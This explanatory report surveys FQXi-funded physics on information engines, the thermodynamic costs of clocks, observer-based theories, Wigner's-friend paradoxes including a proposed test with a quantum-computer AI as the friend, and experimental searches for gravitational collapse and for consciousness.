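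Still and Daimer then made the observer's task harder by slanting the partition, so that the molecule's position along the box does not always reveal which side it is on. They credit grants from the Agency and Information as Fuel rounds. If the partition runs diagonally across the whole box, even a perfect measurement of position gives only 0.28 bits of useful information. When the engine extracts work at twice the temperature of the memory, the best policy is to remember nothing, and memory becomes useful only when the ratio reaches about three. The best memories also involve chance, so the same measurement can lead to different records. A related model, in *The physical observer in a Szilard engine with uncertainty* (2023), has a region where the observer cannot tell which side the molecule is on. When that region fills at least 80% of the box, all the useful information fits in less than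 one bit of memory.

All these figures are for engines that run extremely slowly. An observer running an engine faster would lose more, and Still and Daimer left the size of that loss for later work. According to FQXi's *Thermodynamics of Agency*, the 2018 grant also had the more ambitious aim of finding out whether rules for energy-efficient behavior could help to reconstruct quantum theory, but the engines in these papers are classical.

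### Quantum agents with smaller memories

Thomas Elliott and Mile Gu, whose work won a grant in 2018, studied whether an agent could use less memory if the memory was quantum. In their *Quantum adaptive agents with efficient long-term memories* (2021), an agent repeatedly receives a stimulus and responds with an action. The right response may depend on events from long before, so the agent has to store some summary of its past.

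A classical agent needs a separate memory state for each past that calls for different behavior, even if the difference is slight. If two pasts are equally likely and nearly always lead to the same action, the agent still uses a full bit to tell them apart, and most of that bit never affects what it does. A quantum memory can represent the two pasts by partly overlapping states, which no measurement can reliably distinguish. If the overlap is 0.9, where 0 means fully distinct and 1 means identical, the memory holds only about 0.29 bits. A single agent would still need one whole quantum bit, so getting the full benefit requires compressing the memories of many agents together.

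The paper reports "extreme scaling advantages", meaning that the quantum agents' saving over classical agents can grow as the task becomes more demanding. The comparison is fair because the classical agents have the smallest memories that classical physics allows. But the result is a design procedure rather than a working device, and a real agent would have to protect its quantum states from noise between stimuli. The agents also carry out a strategy that someone has already chosen. Other researchers had found ways for quantum agents to learn strategies faster, and the paper presents both advances as components of "quantum-enhanced artificial intelligences".

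### An engine that lifts a bead

John Bechhoefer's group at Simon Fraser University in Canada built an engine that lifts a weight, as Szilard had imagined. In *Maximizing power and velocity of an information engine*, funded by an Information as Fuel grant, Saha, Lucero and colleagues (2020) used a laser beam to hold a silica bead in water. The beads ranged from 0.5 to 5 micrometers across. Like a spring, the beam pulls the bead toward the center of the trap, while water molecules constantly knock it about. The electronics measured the bead's position every 20 microseconds and, if a random kick had carried it above a set threshold, moved the trap upward so that the bead could not fall all the way back.

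The team had to make sure that the laser was not dragging the bead up. The trap acts like a spring, so its energy depends on the square of the bead's distance from the center. If the bead is 10 nanometers above the center and the trap moves up by 20, the bead is 10 nanometers below the new center and the energy has not changed. The bead can then rise again, lifted by energy from the heat of the water. In practice the bead drifted back a little before the trap moved, so the team moved the trap by slightly less than twice the measured distance.

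The engine worked best when it measured as often as possible and responded to the smallest upward movement. Small beads moved fastest, and beads of medium weight stored the most energy. The top speed was 190 micrometers per second, about ten times as fast as the bacterium *E. coli* swims. The top power was 1,066 kT per second, or roughly 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts, at least ten times that of earlier engines of this kind.

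Those figures leave out the energy needed to acquire and store the information. Saha and colleagues excluded it deliberately, arguing that what a motor achieves can be worth far more than the energy it uses, as when a bacterium escapes a predator. If the electronics stored one new bit for each of the 50,000 measurements per second, Landauer's limit alone would require about 35,000 kT per second, more than 30 times the engine's output. A memory that exploited the similarity between successive measurements could use less energy, though the second law would still prevent a net gain. The actual equipment used vastly more, including up to 0.4 watts of laser light at the trap.

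The engine also wastes information in Still's sense, because it measures downward movements but doesn't use them. It doesn't use sideways movements either, but *Harnessing higher-dimensional fluctuations in an information engine* (2025), a theoretical study, shows how a similar engine could. In that engine, the trap can move to any point on a circle around the bead without doing work, and the controller picks the point that stores the most energy.

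### What it costs to run a clock and to read it

A clock also has to record something, namely how many times it has ticked. This requires an irreversible process, since otherwise the clock could run backward as easily as forward. Theorists had worked out that a simple quantum clock's accuracy is proportional to the entropy it creates per tick. Accuracy, N, is the number of ticks before the clock is likely to be wrong by one whole tick. In that model N = ΔS/2k, so a clock that stays right for 100 ticks must create at least 200k of entropy per tick.

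Natalia Ares of the University of Oxford and colleagues tested whether a larger, classical clock follows a similar rule. *Measuring the thermodynamic cost of timekeeping* (Pearson, Guryanova and colleagues, 2020) credits two Information as Fuel grants and money from both Templeton foundations. The clock was a silicon nitride membrane 50 nanometers thick and 1.5 millimeters square. The researchers shook it with random electrical noise, which acted like heat, and it vibrated about 74,500 times a second. A radio-frequency circuit detected the motion, and each complete vibration counted as a tick.

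As the team increased the noise, the clock became more accurate in proportion to the entropy, until the effect leveled off at high power. The accuracy was about a tenth of the theoretical maximum, probably because the method for picking out ticks ignored part of the signal. N stayed below about 2,900, so the clock would have been off by a full tick in less than 0.04 seconds.

Pearson and colleagues called the relation universal, which was too strong. Barato and Seifert (2016), in *Cost and Precision of Brownian Clocks*, had already shown that a clock under a periodic outside influence can be arbitrarily precise while producing almost no entropy. This exception may matter less than it seems, because a regular outside influence is already a kind of clock. Quantum effects are a more serious exception. According to *Information-thermodynamic bounds on precision in interacting quantum systems*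 (2025), the accuracy of some quantum clocks can grow exponentially with entropy.

The 2020 experiment also left out the entropy that the measuring instruments produced. Ares and several of the same colleagues later measured this entropy in another clock, which Wadhia, Meier and colleagues (2025) describe in *Entropic costs of the quantum-to-classical transition in a microscopic clock*. The February 2025 preprint lists British, European and other funders but not FQXi, so it is a follow-up to the funded work rather than a product of it.

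The later clock consists of two quantum dots cooled to 0.18 degrees above absolute zero. Each dot is a tiny region of a semiconductor that can hold an extra electric charge. The clock ticks once each time a charge enters one dot, hops to the other and leaves. A sensor next to the dots detects each hop. A tick created about 60k of entropy in the dots, while reading it created between 10⁹k and 10¹¹k, depending on the method. Reading the clock therefore created roughly 20 million to 2 billion times as much entropy as running it.

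The reading could even drive the clock. With no voltage across the dots, charges hopped equally often in both directions, so the net count of ticks stayed near zero and the dots created no entropy on average. But an observer who recorded every hop, in either direction, could still estimate the time from how long each state usually lasts. When Wadhia and colleagues reduced the sensor's power too far, they could no longer identify the hops, and the clock stopped working.

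Wadhia and colleagues conclude that reading the ticks is the most fundamental source of entropy in keeping time at this scale. Their measurements show that each method they used must produce some minimum entropy, but not that every possible method must produce anything like 10⁹k. Reading the sensor with a radio-frequency signal dissipated far less energy than using a direct current, and a better method might dissipate even less.

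*Information as fuel for a quantum clock* describes another FQXi project on the same problem, in which Arkady Fedorov, Gerard Milburn and Sally Shrapnel planned a superconducting-circuit clock that could switch between running on work and on information from measurements. In 2023 Fedorov, Milburn and others published an experiment on a different problem, how measuring a quantum clock disturbs its ticking.

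## Funded work on observers and consciousness

The observers in Still's engines and Ares's clocks are devices that keep records, and physics can describe them like any other equipment. Other FQXi grantees asked what follows if the observer is more fundamental than the world, or if the observing device can think.

### A world built from observations

Markus Müller of the Institute for Quantum Optics and Quantum Information in Vienna has tried to start with what an observer sees and work out the world from that, whereas physicists usually start with a description of the world and work out what someone in it will see. He and the philosopher Michael Cuffaro received more than $100,000 for this work in the Observer round, according to Hebden's FQXi article *Could Mind Forge the Universe?* (2019).

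In *Law without law*, Müller (2017) represents an observer by a string of zeros and ones that holds everything in the observer's memory and current observations, conscious or not. At each time step, the observer moves from one string to another. The theory's only postulate is that algorithmic probability determines the chance of each possible next string, and the theory contains no outside world to determine it.

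The algorithmic probability of a string is the chance that a computer program prints it when each bit of the program is chosen by a coin toss. A given n-bit program has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so strings that have short programs are far more likely than strings that need long ones. A string of a million zeros has a short program, but most strings of that length have no program much shorter than themselves. In Müller's theory, an observer's next state is likely if it takes few extra bits to describe, given the current state. If one possible next state takes 10 extra bits and another takes 30, the first is about a million times as likely.

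Müller intends these as objective chances, not as the observer's beliefs. An insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of falling next, although it can't calculate probabilities.

Müller proves from this postulate that, in the long run, observers will see what looks like an external world with simple, probabilistic laws. Roughly, a long-standing pattern tends to continue because an exception would take extra bits to describe. He also proves that observers come to share a world, in the sense that the chances governing your behavior as I see it eventually match those governing your own experience. In some extreme situations they don't match, and Müller calls the person I then see a "probabilistic zombie".

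The theory also offers an answer to a puzzle in cosmology. Some models of the universe predict that brains formed by random fluctuations in space, called Boltzmann brains, vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Someone who accepts such a model seems to have good reason to expect to find themselves in deep space at any moment. Müller replies that counting brains is the wrong way to predict what happens next. In his theory, an ordinary next moment on Earth is more likely because it is simpler to describe.

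Quantum theory is harder to derive from the postulate. Müller derives two of its features: distant particles can have correlations too strong for any theory in which the results already exist and nothing travels faster than light, and nobody can use these correlations to send a message. But many imaginable theories have both features. On the project's page, *Emergent objective reality* (Rotman Institute of Philosophy), Müller called this the least developed part of the theory and listed the rest of the quantum formalism as a problem still to solve.

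Rüdiger Schack, a mathematician who works on QBism, admired the rigor but told Hebden that Müller's agents were "strangely diminished entities, defined by a random process." Schack thinks acting is the defining feature of an agent, but Müller's postulate is only about what observers see. Müller agreed that action is missing from the foundations but denied that this was a flaw. He thinks choice, like emotion, should not be a basic part of any physical theory. He did take up the subject in another FQXi project, *Where agents and algorithms meet*, with Andrew Garner. They proposed to treat an agent as an algorithm whose decisions nobody can predict reliably without simulating it in full. This definition probably wouldn't satisfy Schack, because it is based on prediction rather than action.

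Müller's theory is also hard to test. It mostly agrees with ordinary physics in ordinary situations, and nobody can check from outside whether a person whose brain has been copied into a computer "wakes up" there. Müller hopes that success in physics would justify trusting the theory in such cases. Aguirre cited the project as a model of what the Observer program wanted, though he admitted to the John Templeton Foundation that it "may never go anywhere."

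### Wigner's friend

In 1961, the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend in a sealed laboratory who measures the spin of a particle. The particle starts in an equal superposition of up and down. The friend sees one result, say up. Wigner, who is outside, can apply quantum theory to the whole laboratory, including the friend, and calculate that it is now in a superposition of "the friend saw up" and "the friend saw down". Wigner found this absurd and concluded that quantum theory must break down when applied to a conscious observer.

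The two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, because the friend knows something that Wigner doesn't. Frauchiger and Renner (2018), in *Quantum theory cannot consistently describe the use of itself*, added more people to get a real contradiction. Anna and Ben work in separate sealed laboratories, and Clara and David are outside. (These names replace the paper's letters.) In each round:

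1. Anna tosses a quantum coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3. After heads she sends Ben a particle with spin down, and after tails a particle in an equal superposition of up and down.
2. Ben measures whether the spin is up or down.
3. Clara measures Anna's entire laboratory, and David measures Ben's. Each measurement can come out "ok" or "fail".

The result "ok" corresponds to a superposition in which the laboratory's two possible records combine with a minus sign. A plus sign always gives "fail". After tails, the two possible records in Ben's laboratory combine with a plus sign, so Anna can be certain that David will get "fail".

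Before Clara and David measure, the overall state has three equally weighted parts: heads and down, tails and down, and tails and up. In the two parts with spin down, heads and tails combine with a plus sign, so those parts can't give Clara "ok". If Clara gets "ok", Ben must have found spin up, so he can infer that the coin landed tails. Anna, having seen tails, is certain that David will get "fail". David can follow the same reasoning. But quantum theory also gives a 1 in 12 chance that Clara and David both get "ok", so if the experiment is repeated, David will eventually get "ok" even though everyone has ruled it out.

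Frauchiger and Renner concluded that three assumptions can't all be true. The first is that when quantum theory predicts something with certainty, it is right, for systems of any size. The second is that a person can adopt the conclusions of someone else who reasons correctly with the same theory. The third is that a measurement has only one result for the person who makes it. The first assumption doesn't hold in theories where the wavefunction physically collapses, the second in QBism, and the third in the many-worlds interpretation.

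Frauchiger and Renner (2016), *Single-world interpretations of quantum theory cannot be self-consistent*, made a stronger claim. It treated consistency as essential and concluded that anyone who trusted quantum theory at all scales had to accept many worlds. The 2018 version leaves open which assumption is wrong. Some critics think this version also relies on an unstated assumption. *How Quantum Mechanics can consistently describe the use of itself* points out that Clara and David have to treat Anna's and Ben's measurements as if they caused no collapse. Anna reasons as if her own result were settled, while Clara has to treat the same result as part of a superposition. *Nature Communications*, which had published the 2018 version, was still publishing replies in 2024, including Polychronakos (2024), *Quantum mechanical rules for observed observers and the consistency of quantum theory*.

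FQXi lists the Frauchiger-Renner paradox among the achievements of its Observer program and credits Renner and Lídia del Rio with work on the observer's role. But Frauchiger and Renner posted the first version of their paper in April 2016, the year of the Observer round, and thanked Swiss, European and South African funders, not FQXi. FQXi probably did not fund the original work, though it may have supported later work.

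### Putting an AI in the laboratory

No one can isolate a human in a laboratory well enough for someone outside to reverse a thought. In principle, a program running on a quantum computer could take the friend's place, because the computer can run its steps backward. *A "thoughtful" Local Friendliness no-go theorem* (Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel, 2022) works out an experiment in which the friend is a human-level AI called QUALL-E.

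Their theorem builds on one that Kok-Wei Bong, Wiseman, Cavalcanti and others proved in *A strong no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox* (2019). The AI and a distant experimenter, Bob, each receive one particle from an entangled pair. The AI measures its particle and has a thought about the result. Alice, who controls the AI's computer, then chooses at random either to ask the AI what it saw or to reverse the whole computation, including the thought, and measure the particle herself. Bob also chooses at random between two measurements.

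Suppose that the AI's thought was a definite event in every run, including the runs in which Alice erased it, and that Alice's and Bob's choices can't affect distant events. Then the correlation between Alice's and Bob's results can't exceed a certain limit. Quantum theory predicts that it will. Wiseman and colleagues divided the assumptions behind the limit into four about reality and added two about technology. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) also discusses them:

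- **Local Agency:** a random choice is uncorrelated with relevant events that no signal from it could reach, even at the speed of light.
- **Physical Supervenience:** a thought depends on a physical process in a particular place, such as a brain or a computer.
- **Ego Absolutism:** my communicable thoughts are real without qualification, and not just relative to some world or person.
- **Friendliness:** if another party shows cognitive ability at least equal to mine, it has thoughts, and those it communicates are as real as mine.
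- **Human-level AI** can run on a digital computer.
- **Quantum computers** can be very large and very fast.

If the experiment succeeded and the correlations exceeded the limit, at least one of the first four assumptions would have to be false. QBism and Hugh Everett's original version of many worlds already reject Ego Absolutism. Bohmian mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions and can influence each other instantly, rejects Local Agency. Someone might also reject Friendliness and say that the AI never had a thought. But physicists who say that quantum theory needs no interpretation would have a problem, because they have no reason to reject any of the four. If the correlations stayed within the limit, the result would be new physics, according to the abstract of an April talk at ASU's Beyond Center (2026).

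Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, found a gap in the argument. There might be one friend before the measurement, two afterward who have seen different results, and one again when Alice has finished. Each friend's thoughts would be completely real, but the proof would have no single result to use. Kent does not claim this happens, but thinks the theorem needs an extra assumption to exclude it.

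Kent's other objection is to how Wiseman and colleagues use the word "thought", which they define by cognitive ability to avoid arguing about consciousness. But they defend Ego Absolutism with Descartes's point that people are surer of their own thoughts than of anything else, and Kent argues that this certainty comes from being conscious. If he is right, the argument applies to an AI only if the AI is conscious, and measuring its abilities would not settle whether it is.

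The experiment is probably decades away. *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024), a NASA review that Rieffel co-wrote, judged that both the AI and the quantum computer could be feasible "within the next decades". It added that the two sides would have to be at least as far apart as the Earth and the Moon. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to travel that far, so the AI would have time to finish its thought before any signal from Bob could reach it. The computer is likely to be the harder part, because it has to run the whole AI without leaking any information.

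Researchers have already tried simpler friends, including a single photon, which hardly anyone believes can think. *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (2024) reports violations on small quantum computers, though with loopholes, and proposes larger versions. Cavalcanti expects that a few hundred good qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) could run very simple programs as observers, according to FQXi's *Schrödinger's A.I. Could Test the Foundations of Reality*.

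FQXi gave Cavalcanti more than $60,000 to prepare for the AI test with Wiseman and the philosopher Peter Evans. Wiseman also won a grant with Antoine Tilloy for *Quantum and consciousness*, on possible experiments and what they would mean for different interpretations. A third grant, *Conscious Encapsulated Observers*, went to Caslav Brukner and Veronika Baumann to study the friend's perspective.

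### Looking for collapse underground

Some physicists think that large superpositions never last long enough for Wigner's problem to arise. Roger Penrose and Lajos Diósi independently proposed that gravity destroys them. If an object is in two places at once, its mass has two different distributions. The difference between them determines a gravitational energy E, and the superposition should last for about ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A heavier object has a larger E and collapses sooner.

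Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff used this idea to build a theory of consciousness called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. They suggest that superpositions form in microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes inside neurons, and that each gravitational collapse produces a moment of experience.

Diósi also supplied equations for how the collapse happens. In them, random noise constantly jostles every particle, so charged particles should give off faint radiation. The amount of radiation is proportional to 1/R₀³, where R₀ is the length over which the theory smears out each particle's mass, so doubling R₀ reduces the radiation to an eighth. Without smearing, E would be infinite and everything would collapse instantly.

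Catalina Curceanu, Diósi and others looked for the radiation with a germanium detector at Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, where the rock overhead cuts cosmic rays by a factor of nearly a million. *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) reports that the detector recorded 576 events in the chosen energy range in about 62 days. The team expected 506 from known radioactivity and found no convincing evidence that collapse had caused the rest.

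Penrose had suggested that a natural value for R₀ is the distance over which quantum and thermal motion spreads out an atomic nucleus. For the germanium crystal, this is about 5 picometers (trillionths of a meter). With that value, the team's formula gives roughly 140,000 events. The data require R₀ to be at least 54 picometers, so they rule out the combination of Diósi's equations and Penrose's value.

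Later experiments have raised the limit. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, compare the results using the same conventions:

| Experiment | Published | R₀ must be greater than |
|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso | 2021 | 54 picometers |
| Majorana Demonstrator | 2022, corrected 2023 | about 87 picometers |
| XENONnT | 2026 | 450 picometers |

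XENONnT, also at Gran Sasso, is a dark-matter detector containing 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for X-rays in the detector's 2021 data. At these low energies, the radiation from an atom's protons and electrons partly cancels, and this was the first such search to allow for that. It found no sign of collapse. The paper, published in March 2026, also tightened the limits on continuous spontaneous localization, a collapse theory that doesn't involve gravity, by a factor of about 135. That excluded the parameter values the theory's inventors originally favored, at least in the standard version of the theory.

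FQXi's funding supported Curceanu, who joined the large XENON team with two colleagues for the analysis. It did not pay for the detector. One of the two FQXi grants the paper cites came from the Consciousness round.

A wide range of values for R₀ is still possible. For collapse to prevent people from seeing a superposition of an object about 10 micrometers across, R₀ has to be below roughly 100,000 picometers, more than 200 times the XENONnT limit. The noise in Diósi's equations is also equally strong at all frequencies. A version with less noise at high frequencies would produce less of the radiation that these detectors look for.

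In 2022, Curceanu, Diósi and others applied the Gran Sasso result to Orch OR and concluded that the simplest version, which uses Diósi's equations, was highly implausible. Defenders of Orch OR reply that Penrose never adopted those equations. *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (2023) accepts that the experiment refuted one variant but argues that Penrose and Hameroff held a different one.

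Curceanu and colleagues now make much the same distinction about gravitational collapse in general. Penrose has proposed how long a superposition lasts but not how it ends, so his idea predicts no radiation, and the experiments have not tested it. They therefore don't rule out Orch OR, but Orch OR makes few predictions because it has no equations for collapse. A direct test would put a small mirror in two places at once and watch for collapse, but shielding the mirror well enough remains very difficult. Even if the superposition collapsed when Penrose predicts, the link to consciousness would need separate evidence.

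### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a different physical basis for consciousness. According to integrated information theory (IIT), a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another in ways that the parts can't account for separately. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures this. A camera sensor may record millions of pixels, but each one works independently, so the sensor as a whole has a Φ of zero. A brain has many loops between its parts and should have a high Φ, though nobody can calculate Φ for anything so large.

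Because Φ depends on physical wiring, two machines could behave identically while only one was conscious. IIT therefore conflicts with the Friendliness assumption, under which an AI is judged by its abilities. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that IIT also implies that a big enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a person. Tononi accepted this, while Aaronson thought it refuted the theory.

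An FQXi grant brought IIT together with Müller's approach. The philosophers David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen had suggested that consciousness might cause collapse, using IIT to say which systems are conscious. If they are right, quantum computers designed to have more Φ should lose their superpositions sooner, so experiments could test the idea. Müller thinks collapse is not a physical process. In what FQXi describes as an "adversarial collaboration", he and McQueen planned to compare their models and see whether each could use the other's mathematical tools.

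More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in 2023 calling IIT pseudoscience, and critics renewed the charge in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025, arguing that the theory's central claims can't be tested. Tononi and others replied in the same journal. That April, *Nature* published a test with 256 participants, funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, that compared IIT with global neuronal workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. IIT's supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as a person saw an image, but the researchers did not find this. Workspace theory also failed an important prediction, about brain activity when the image disappeared. The experiment did not measure Φ, so the results count more against IIT's prediction about synchronization than against Φ.

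### Infants and animals

FQXi funded some experiments on consciousness in infants and animals, including whales, none of which can report what they experience. Moshe Shay Ben-Haim, who won the 2022 mini-grant on conscious and unconscious learning, had already helped develop one test that doesn't depend on such reports. In an experiment published in 2021, a cue flashed on one side of a screen before a target appeared on the other. When the cue was easy to see, people learned to look toward the side where the target would appear. When it was too brief to notice, it drew their eyes to the wrong side. Rhesus monkeys showed the same reversal, which suggests that they too have both conscious and unconscious perception.
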